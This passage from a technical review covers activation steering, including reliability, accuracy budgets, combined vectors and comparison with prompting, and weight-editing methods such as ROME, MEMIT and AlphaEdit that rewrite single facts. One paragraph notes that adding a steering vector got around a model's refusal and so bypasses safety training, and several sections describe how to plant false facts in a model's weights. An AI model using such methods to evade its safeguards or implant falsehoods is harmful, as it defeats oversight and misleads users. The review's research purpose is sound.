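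The need for knowledge does not distinguish the traits that steered well from those that steered badly. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the successful traits mostly resemble how models already write and affect the whole response, whereas a rhyme matters most at the end of a line. Pushing every token in the same direction suits a formal tone better than a rhyme. A fact about Marie Curie also belongs in a particular sentence, so the need for precise placement could explain some of the failures that Bas and Novak attribute to knowledge. Placement cannot explain every result, because third-person narration steered badly even though it runs through a whole text, and rhetorical questions steered well even though they appear only occasionally.

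### Why the same vector helps on one question and backfires on another

A steering vector can strengthen a tendency on average but weaken it on some questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on two chat models, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how much the vector raised the model's score for the answer showing the tendency, relative to the other answer. For several tendencies, the vector lowered this relative score on almost half the questions.

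Whether the answer showing the tendency was labelled A or B explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that each letter marked that answer equally often. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the matching answer was A. Balancing can keep the difference between the letters out of the vector, but it cannot ensure that the vector works equally well for both.

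Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the tendency. Vectors that worked with the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not normally do.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis posted in February 2026, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the model's activations. It used 36 such question sets and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs of examples to make each vector and 500 new questions to test it. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the tendency.

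Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven types, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The different types produced vectors for the same tendency that pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But no type was clearly best, and all of them generally worked poorly on the same tendencies. This suggests that the problem comes from how the model represents those tendencies.

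Two measurements predicted which tendencies would steer reliably. One, which Braun calls directional agreement, is how closely the differences in activations between paired examples align with their average, the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have differences (2, 0) and (−1.6, 1.2). Both differences have length 2, but they largely cancel, so their average, (0.2, 0.6), has length 0.63. Its cosine with each difference is only 0.32, so adding it moves neither example far in the intended direction. If both differences were (2, 0), the average would also be (2, 0) and the cosine would be 1.

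Braun found the same cancellation in the real vectors. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average vector for the most steerable tendencies and more than four times as long for the least steerable, even though the lengths of the differences varied to a similar degree in both groups.

The other predictor is how well the two groups of examples separate along the steering direction. Braun projects every activation onto that direction and calculates

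*d*′ = |*m*₊ − *m*₋| / √((*s*₊² + *s*₋²)/2)

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average projections with and without the tendency, and *s*₊² and *s*₋² are the variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. In that case no fixed push suits every example, because one that is large enough for some examples is too large for others.

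This appears to contradict Bas and Novak, who found no relation between a vector's separation and how well it steered (a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours). But they measured separation as the difference between the two groups' averages, without dividing by the spread. Two groups can have distant averages and still overlap, so the raw difference may not predict steering even if *d*′ does. The two studies also measured success differently, one by scoring free text for the trait and the other by a choice between two answers.

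Both of Braun's measurements use only the activations already recorded to make the vector, so a researcher can check them before steering anything. The evidence comes from one fairly old model and multiple-choice questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of the experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the findings to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector. They are less sure about methods that also multiply the activations by a matrix and so can push different inputs in different directions.

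### How far a model can go before other abilities suffer

A vector can change a tendency reliably and still do too much harm elsewhere. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj set a limit on that harm and looked for the largest change in behaviour within it. Raj used contrastive activation addition on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tried to both strengthen and weaken each of the seven tendencies from Panickssery and colleagues, for a total of 56 cases.

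Raj chose the layer first, using only questions about the tendency. After a quick scan that added and subtracted the vector at every layer, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. That layer was roughly a third to a half of the way through the stack in three of the models, and about two thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5.

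With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength under a budget. The budget protected three standard tests: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for common sense. A strength α was acceptable if

min over the tests of *L*(α) ≥ −ε

where *L* is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, if the worst interval ran from −2.6 to −0.4 points, the strength would pass with a budget of 3 but fail with a budget of 1. If nothing passed, Raj left the model unsteered. Otherwise Raj froze the layer and strength and tested them on new questions, with no second attempt after a failure.

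| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5% of usable) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a case had to keep both the change in behaviour and the protected abilities. The change in behaviour was easier to keep. Across all the frozen settings, the probability of the intended answer shifted by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new questions. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 usable cases kept the change in behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on abilities.

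Some of those failures may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a harmless vector changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong. The average change in accuracy is zero, but the confidence interval extends about one point below zero, so the vector would often fail a 1-point budget. The results for the 3-point budget are therefore a better guide to how much steering reduces accuracy.

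Raj also tested whether the vectors' directions mattered, using three controls at every frozen setting. The first replaced the vector with random directions of the same length. The second recalculated the vector after randomly swapping the labels within the pairs of examples. The third adjusted random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three had average effects close to zero, so disturbance alone does not explain the results. The comparison with shuffled labels was the least decisive, with the real vector exceeding the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones in 72.5% of settings overall but in only 53.1% of those for Llama 3.1.

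The 3-point budget covered only three tests, and the models got worse at other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single case. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63% on ordinary text, and it rose more with stronger vectors. A researcher who wants to make a maths tutor more cautious should therefore include maths in the budget.

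Steering had less predictable effects on free text than on multiple choice. Raj had a language model score open-ended answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, averaged 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever direction Raj steered. This looks more like general damage than control, and gives another reason to doubt the large hallucination effect in Bas and Novak's results. In 12 of 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1, at least one answer was still unfinished at a generous length limit.

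### New tasks and several vectors at once

People usually want a style for a particular document, so Subbiah and colleagues took vectors made from short general questions and applied them to writing summaries and emails. The source texts included news stories, film reviews and reviews of academic papers. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, which may leave less room for a personal style. Second-person narration and headings transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style improved.

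Some of this gap may come from differences in scoring. GPT-4.1-mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 with different instructions. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the judge as well as the task. The change of scale makes the size of the loss uncertain, but it would not explain why some traits fell and others rose.

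Personal preferences also come in sets. A user might want a formal email with short sentences and no emojis, which would take three vectors. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to combine vectors:

- removing from one vector the part that overlaps with the other, then adding both
- adding each vector at a different layer
- averaging the vectors at their tuned strengths
- scaling all the vectors to length 1, averaging them and multiplying by one shared strength

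With every method, using two vectors together lowered the average trait score by 20 to 40 points in Qwen and by 16 to 26 in Llama, compared with using each vector alone. The first three methods also left much of the text incoherent. In Qwen, their coherence scores ranged from 37 to 48, below the threshold of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues set. The fourth method scored 76 for coherence at layer 20 and 97 at layer 16, but its average trait score at layer 16 was only 36.5.

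With four vectors, most methods produced little of the requested traits or none. The fourth method became more coherent as traits were added, and its formula explains why:

*h* → *h* + α × (1/*n*) × (*v*₁/‖*v*₁‖ + … + *v*ₙ/‖*v*ₙ‖)

If the directions are unrelated, each trait receives a push of α/*n*, and the total push has length α/√*n*. Going from one trait to four therefore cuts the total push by half and the push for each trait by three quarters. The text recovers because the model is steered less. Raising α would restore the traits but also bring back the strong total push that damages coherence, and α would need retuning for every new combination.

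### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A written instruction may work better than a vector that weakens when the task changes or another vector is added. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the main options directly. They took 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a language model generate 144 training examples for each. They gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions while steering them to include the concept. For each vector, they used half the instructions to find the best strength and the other half to test the vector at that strength.

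The overall score is the one Hewitt and colleagues used for references to islands. A judge gives marks of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low mark on any of them lowers the score sharply. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A steered model that talks fluently about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

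| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Most of the vectors in this section are simply differences between average activations, a method that scored about a quarter as high as prompting. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, few of which are active at once. It supplies vectors without labelled examples, but they scored even lower. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the trained vector and LoReFT scored fairly close to prompting. Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, from about 0.7 to 1.07, but the trained vector did not.

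Later work has reduced the gap for autoencoders. *AXBENCH* had relied on automatic labels to choose autoencoder directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores by choosing directions according to their effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched directions to topics that people had tagged on question-and-answer forums. These directions scored close to LoRA but below prompting. However, the study kept only the 50 best matches between directions and tags, so it tested only topics for which the autoencoder already had a promising direction. It may not have one for the topic a user needs.

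The choice of concepts also limits what *AXBENCH* can show about tendencies. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject or level, and Wu and colleagues themselves say that the list leans towards concepts tied to particular tokens. Making every answer mention a bridge is different from making a model more agreeable, so the *AXBENCH* results are compatible with Bas and Novak's finding that vectors were competitive with prompts for personality traits. However, the low coherence in Bas and Novak's experiment would probably have greatly lowered those vectors' *AXBENCH* scores.

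Training produces better vectors. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the strength α together with the direction *v*, so nobody has to search for a strength for each new vector. Joint training can become unstable because α and *v* affect the same product α*v*. Their analysis shows that if one learns faster, the other has to learn proportionally slower. They also add the vector only while the model reads the prompt. It still influences later tokens through the attention blocks, but it no longer disturbs each new token directly. On *AXBENCH*, this did better than adding a vector throughout the text. However, the method requires an optimisation run for each concept, so it loses some of the simplicity that made steering attractive.

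Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. For most practical purposes, this is a good reason to use a prompt. Steering matters more when the model will not do what the prompt asks. The model that refused to write anything "evil" for Zeng and colleagues showed the trait once they added a vector. This helps researchers study a harmful tendency or test a safeguard against it, but it also gives anyone with access to the activations an easy way around a model's safety training.

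Bao and colleagues argue more broadly that prompts are brittle and laborious to write, while fine-tuning is expensive and changes the weights in ways that are hard to interpret. *AXBENCH* did not score methods on these points, or on how easily a vector can be removed. It also did not test what happens when a user tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, where a vector would have the clearest advantage over a prompt.

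## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

An insert that changes where a model places the Space Needle, but not other buildings, has to act only when the Space Needle is mentioned. A change to the weights can do this because its effect depends on the input, unlike that of a steering vector. The methods below treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Space Needle*, *is in the city of*, *Seattle*, and try to replace the object.

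### A feed-forward layer as a memory

The view of feed-forward blocks as memories goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that each detector's vector favours the tokens that tend to follow the detected pattern.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) take a coarser view in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treating the whole second matrix, W, as one memory. Its input is the list of all the detectors' responses, called the key *k*. Its output, W*k*, is called the value, and the block adds it to the residual stream. (W multiplies a column of numbers here, so it is the transpose of the W_out in the introduction.) At the last token of a subject's name, *k* represents the subject and W*k* carries its attributes, such as being a tower and being in Seattle.

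In a memory of this kind, W is the matrix that makes WK as close as possible to V, where the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values. All the pairs share the entries of W instead of having separate slots, so writing a new pair can disturb the old ones.

### Causal tracing

To find the layers that matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues developed *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researcher records every activation. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which obscures the subject, so the model will probably get the city wrong. The third run uses the same noise, but the researcher restores one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information needed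 to predict the city.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring only one layer's feed-forward output had almost no effect, which suggests that the model builds up the answer over several layers.

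In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early activation but fixed the outputs of the later feed-forward blocks at that token to their values from the noisy run. The early activation then lost its effect, so it must have worked through those blocks. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's attributes at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. There were exceptions, such as a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, where the model relied on "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" hardly mattered.

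### The ROME update

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes a new key-value pair into W at one middle layer. The new key *k*∗ represents the subject, and the new value *v*∗ encodes the new fact. The edited matrix W' should map *k*∗ to exactly *v*∗ while fitting the old pairs as closely as possible.

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best fit to the old pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

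WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Adding the requirement W'*k*∗ = *v*∗ introduces a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the condition becomes

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W' − W)C = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, so W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ. The requirement W'*k*∗ = *v*∗ then fixes Λ, and the result is

W' = W + (*v*∗ − W*k*∗)(C⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / (*k*∗ᵀC⁻¹*k*∗)

The difference *v*∗ − W*k*∗ is what the memory should return for the subject minus what it returns now. C records which directions are common among the stored keys. The keys a model stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys the model produces when it processes Wikipedia text.

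To get *k*∗, they run the model on the subject's name after about 50 short random openings and average the resulting keys. They find *v*∗ by optimisation. With all the weights frozen, they replace the block's output at the end of the subject's name with a trial vector *z* and adjust *z* by gradient descent to minimise

average of −log P(new object | opening + prompt) + KL divergence on "[subject] is a"

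The first term makes the new object likely after the prompt. The second penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit places it in Paris. The best *z* becomes *v*∗. ROME therefore involves some training, but only of one vector, and the formula then gives the change to the weights.

For any other key *k*, the formula gives

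W'*k* = W*k* + (*v*∗ − W*k*∗) × (*k*∗ᵀC⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀC⁻¹*k*∗)

The fraction measures how much *k* overlaps with the edited key. Take a memory with two numbers in each key and value, W = C = I (the identity matrix), *k*∗ = (1, 0) and *v*∗ = (0, 1). Before the edit, every key returns itself. Afterwards:

- (1, 0) returns (0, 1), as intended.
- (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it has no overlap with *k*∗.
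- (0.6, 0.8) used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4), because it has an overlap of 0.6 and receives 60% of the change.

If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle, (0.6, 0.8) might stand for another tower in Seattle, and the edit has also partly changed the location stored for that tower.

C can reduce this interference for common keys, but it can increase it for rarer ones. Suppose keys in the direction of (0.6, 0.8) are so frequent that C is ten times as large along that direction as at right angles to it. The overlap of (0.6, 0.8) then drops from 0.6 to about 0.09, and the key returns (0.51, 0.89), close to its old value. But the rarer key (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, now has an overlap of −0.64 and returns (0.64, 0.36).

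Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for this purpose. The table shows results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the share of prompts for which the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one. The last column covers neighbouring subjects, which share the original object and should keep it. For example, after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

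| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours keep the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. The edit did not also turn the physicist Robert Millikan into a doctor, as edits by several other methods did. But 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic measures. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A harder test is whether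 a model uses an edited fact in its reasoning.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer, the edits that generalised best were in the middle layers, where the traces were strongest. This seemed to confirm the tracing results, but the comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the trace of a particular fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit.

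"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether edits work better at the layers where a fact seems to be stored. It used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completed correctly, and traced each one to estimate which layers stored it. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that researchers usually edit. Each fact was then edited to a false answer at nine different layers, and success was measured as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces (a correlation of −0.13).

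There was little variation to explain, since average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored rewordings and neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods, another model and another dataset. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing the true fact or strengthening it. The task most like tracing was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. Even on that task, the trace explained only about 3% more of the variation.

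Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to. Every block adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is close to Meng and colleagues' original conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, tracing may correctly locate a fact but be little help in choosing where to write a new one. Hase and colleagues do credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as the place to edit.

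Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more detailed mechanism. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The first is 1 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for one about the Colosseum, while the second is 0 for both. The model uses neither number to tell the two cities apart. Copying the Eiffel Tower's projection on the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 into the Colosseum's activation changes that activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the intervention affects later layers through a path that the model does not normally use.

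Makelov and colleagues show that interventions along one direction correspond approximately to rank-one weight edits. This means ROME could succeed at a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for where the fact was stored.

More recent work still picks a layer to edit but uses other methods to find it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact, using a variant of ROME on three models. The single layer was usually almost as good. The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, where GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 with the single layer, 0.89 with the best layer for each fact and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. Trying every layer is slow, so the paper estimates the best one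 from gradients on a sample of edits.

Tracing may still suit some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but this did not hold in general. These comparisons are between layers, so they do not contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts. Testing a few layers seems safer than relying on the trace.

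### Learned editors and external memories

Some editing methods do not depend on a theory of where a model stores facts. MEND, an early hypernetwork for facts from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted edit. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δ*u*ᵀ, where *u* is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output, so MEND's networks can work on these two vectors instead of the full matrix. For one of the feed-forward matrices in the smallest Llama 3 model, the two vectors have 18,432 entries in total, compared with 58.7 million in the full matrix.

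MEND assumes that new edits will resemble the ones it trained on. In Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL, it made the new object more likely than the true one on 99.1% of edited prompts but only 65.4% of rewordings, and the true object stayed more likely on only 37.9% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. A version trained on CounterFact reached 97.0% on rewordings but only 5.5% on neighbouring subjects. MEND also depends on the model's original weights, so it becomes less effective as edits change them, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023). A successor, MALMEN, can make thousands of edits at once.

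Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, describe several methods that keep new facts outside the original weights:

- SERAC uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns a stored edit. If it does not, the original model answers.
- GRACE keeps a table of corrected activations to substitute when a matching input arrives.
- T-Patcher adds one new neuron for each edit.
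- IKE retrieves relevant examples and puts them in the prompt.

These edits are easy to undo and have few side effects. The difficulty is instead in recognising when a stored fact is relevant. This is easy for a reworded question, but harder for one that depends on the fact without naming its subject.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The matrix K₁ holds one key for each new fact and M₁ holds the values they should return. The change to the weights is

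Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = λE[*kk*ᵀ]

R is the error that the old weights make on the new facts. E[*kk*ᵀ] is an average over keys from ordinary text, and λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones.

ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT uses a least-squares fit instead, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main difference between the two objectives. In the two-number example with C₀ = I, MEMIT's formula sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old and new values, and (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1). Both the edit and the interference are half as large as with ROME. A smaller λ would bring the edit closer to its target but increase the interference. ROME has no equivalent setting, because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the result of its formula.

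MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since large changes to a single layer tend to make a model less robust. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first optimises a vector *z*, the layer 8 activation at the end of the subject's name that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between *z* and the current activation, measures the difference again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It has to remeasure after each edit because changing one layer changes the inputs of all the later ones.

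MEMIT assumes that W is already a least-squares fit to the old memories, and that keys from ordinary text are a fair sample of them. It also assumes that no two edits give different objects for the same subject and relation. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the rewordings correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left the model with 21.0% accuracy on the edited prompts and 0.9% on unrelated facts.

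### Protecting old keys: AlphaEdit

MEMIT trades off preserving old memories against storing new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes to the weights W that leave the outputs for old keys the same. If K₀ holds the keys to protect, the change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. They say such a change lies in the null space of K₀.

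To build it, they collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the directions in which those keys vary. They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero, the directions that the protected keys hardly use. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, the projection P = UUᵀ removes everything else. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

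where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to leave undisturbed. The I comes from a penalty on large changes. P does not depend on the new facts, so a researcher computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

In the running example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the key to protect. The projection leaves only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). If we make the size penalty negligible, (1, 0) returns (0, 1) as intended, and (0.6, 0.8) still returns its original output. But the unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (0.75, 0.25). A key made up entirely of protected directions could not be edited, because P would reduce it to zero.

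AlphaEdit therefore depends on the protected keys leaving some directions free and on the new subject's key lying partly along them. In a real model, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only keys like those in the sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits made in sequence to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and MEMIT scored 65.7%. On neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, both well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

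### Several facts about the same subject

All three methods identify a fact by its subject, which causes a problem when someone wants to change both the chief executive and the headquarters of Apple. The two edits have nearly the same key but need different values, and W can return only one value for each key. If the edits count equally, a least-squares fit returns something near the average of the two values, which may express neither fact. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found that MEMIT's performance fell sharply on batches of edits that share a subject, and proposed optimising one value that makes all the new facts about that subject likely.

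Rewriting a fact works if the prompt has the same form as the one used in the edit. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that it often fails when a user asks a question instead. On Qwen2.5 7B, the editing method MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2% when the prompt was a statement to complete, such as "The CEO of Apple is", but 75.5% when it was an instruction to answer a question. In one case, they edited in four new facts about Imo State, in Nigeria, including a location in Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. When asked where Imo State was, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge put it in Poland.

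The model recognised the subject, since keys for the same subject in different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to two other quantities. The first is how much random noise can be added to the new value before the model stops reliably giving the new answer. This averaged 92.9 for a single edit but 23.3 for a value shared by several facts. The second is the angle between the gradients for different facts about a subject. They were almost at right angles, so the shared value has to meet several unrelated constraints, and few vectors meet them all.

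The second quantity is how far the edit's output moves when the form of the prompt changes:

D = ‖Δ(*k*′ − *k*)‖

Here *k* is the key from the original statement and *k*′ the key from the question. D averaged 26.1, above the tolerance of 23.3. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to C. Multiplying by C⁻¹ enlarges differences in directions that are rare in ordinary text, and changing the form of the prompt can produce such differences. In the two-number example, if a question moves the key from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), ROME adds the same change for both keys when C = I. With the C that protects (0.6, 0.8), the question's key receives only 87% of the change that the original key receives.

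Their method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix, which reduced D to 17.4. It also optimises the shared value on eight phrasings of each fact to make it more tolerant. On the instructed questions, RoSE raised the score from 75.5% to 86.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 75.1% to 87.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the locality score fell by half a point or less. However, RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject together.

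The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues overstate it when they call the failure deterministic. The average D was above the average tolerance, yet about three quarters of the questions were still answered correctly. Tolerance to random noise may also differ from tolerance to the particular shift that a question causes. In Llama 3.1, replacing C reduced D only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7, so the varied phrasings must account for part of the improvement.

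Liu and colleagues argue that C, which is meant to protect other facts, is mostly unnecessary because different subjects already have nearly unrelated keys, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen2.5 7B. Similar subjects are the exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5, close to the overlap of 0.6 in the example. When the researchers edited the model to attribute the release of the iPhone 16 to Elon Musk, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to him, with or without C.

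Their account also casts doubt on the good results for single edits. A tolerance of 92.9 means the model gives the new answer even when the value is badly distorted. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting, in which the model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up. Rewording a question about the edited fact would not reveal this, because the new object is the right answer to that question.

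## Whether the model uses and believes a rewritten fact

Asking a reworded question is an easy test of an edit. In harder tests, the model must write the whole answer without help, choose between the old answer and the new one, or solve a problem that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it.

### How scoring can flatter an edit

Many evaluations of knowledge editing use *teacher forcing*, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer each time the model predicts the next one. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores with and without this help. One edit in the paper should change the model's answer for who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene from Aubert to John Russell Hind. With teacher forcing, the scorer records the model's first word, then supplies "John" whatever that word was and asks for the next one, then supplies "John Russell"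 and asks for the last. If the score counts each word separately, a model that starts with "Aubert" can still get two words out of three, even though a user would have seen only the wrong name.

A model that gets every word right under teacher forcing would also write the answer unaided if it always picks the most probable word. The extra points must therefore come from partly right answers, or from answers that start correctly and then run on, because teacher forcing also ends the answer in the right place.

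Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three methods: AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave the outputs for old keys unchanged; RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to find weight changes that survive later edits; and UltraEdit, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The table gives the percentage of edited questions for which the model gave the new answer.

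| Method | With teacher forcing | Exact match without it | Judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |

Teacher forcing adds 18 points to AlphaEdit's score and 31 to UltraEdit's. Even an unedited model scores almost 46% with it. The difference is larger on Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit scores 90.63 with teacher forcing and 63.98 without it, and UltraEdit scores 74.20 with it and 23.29 without it.

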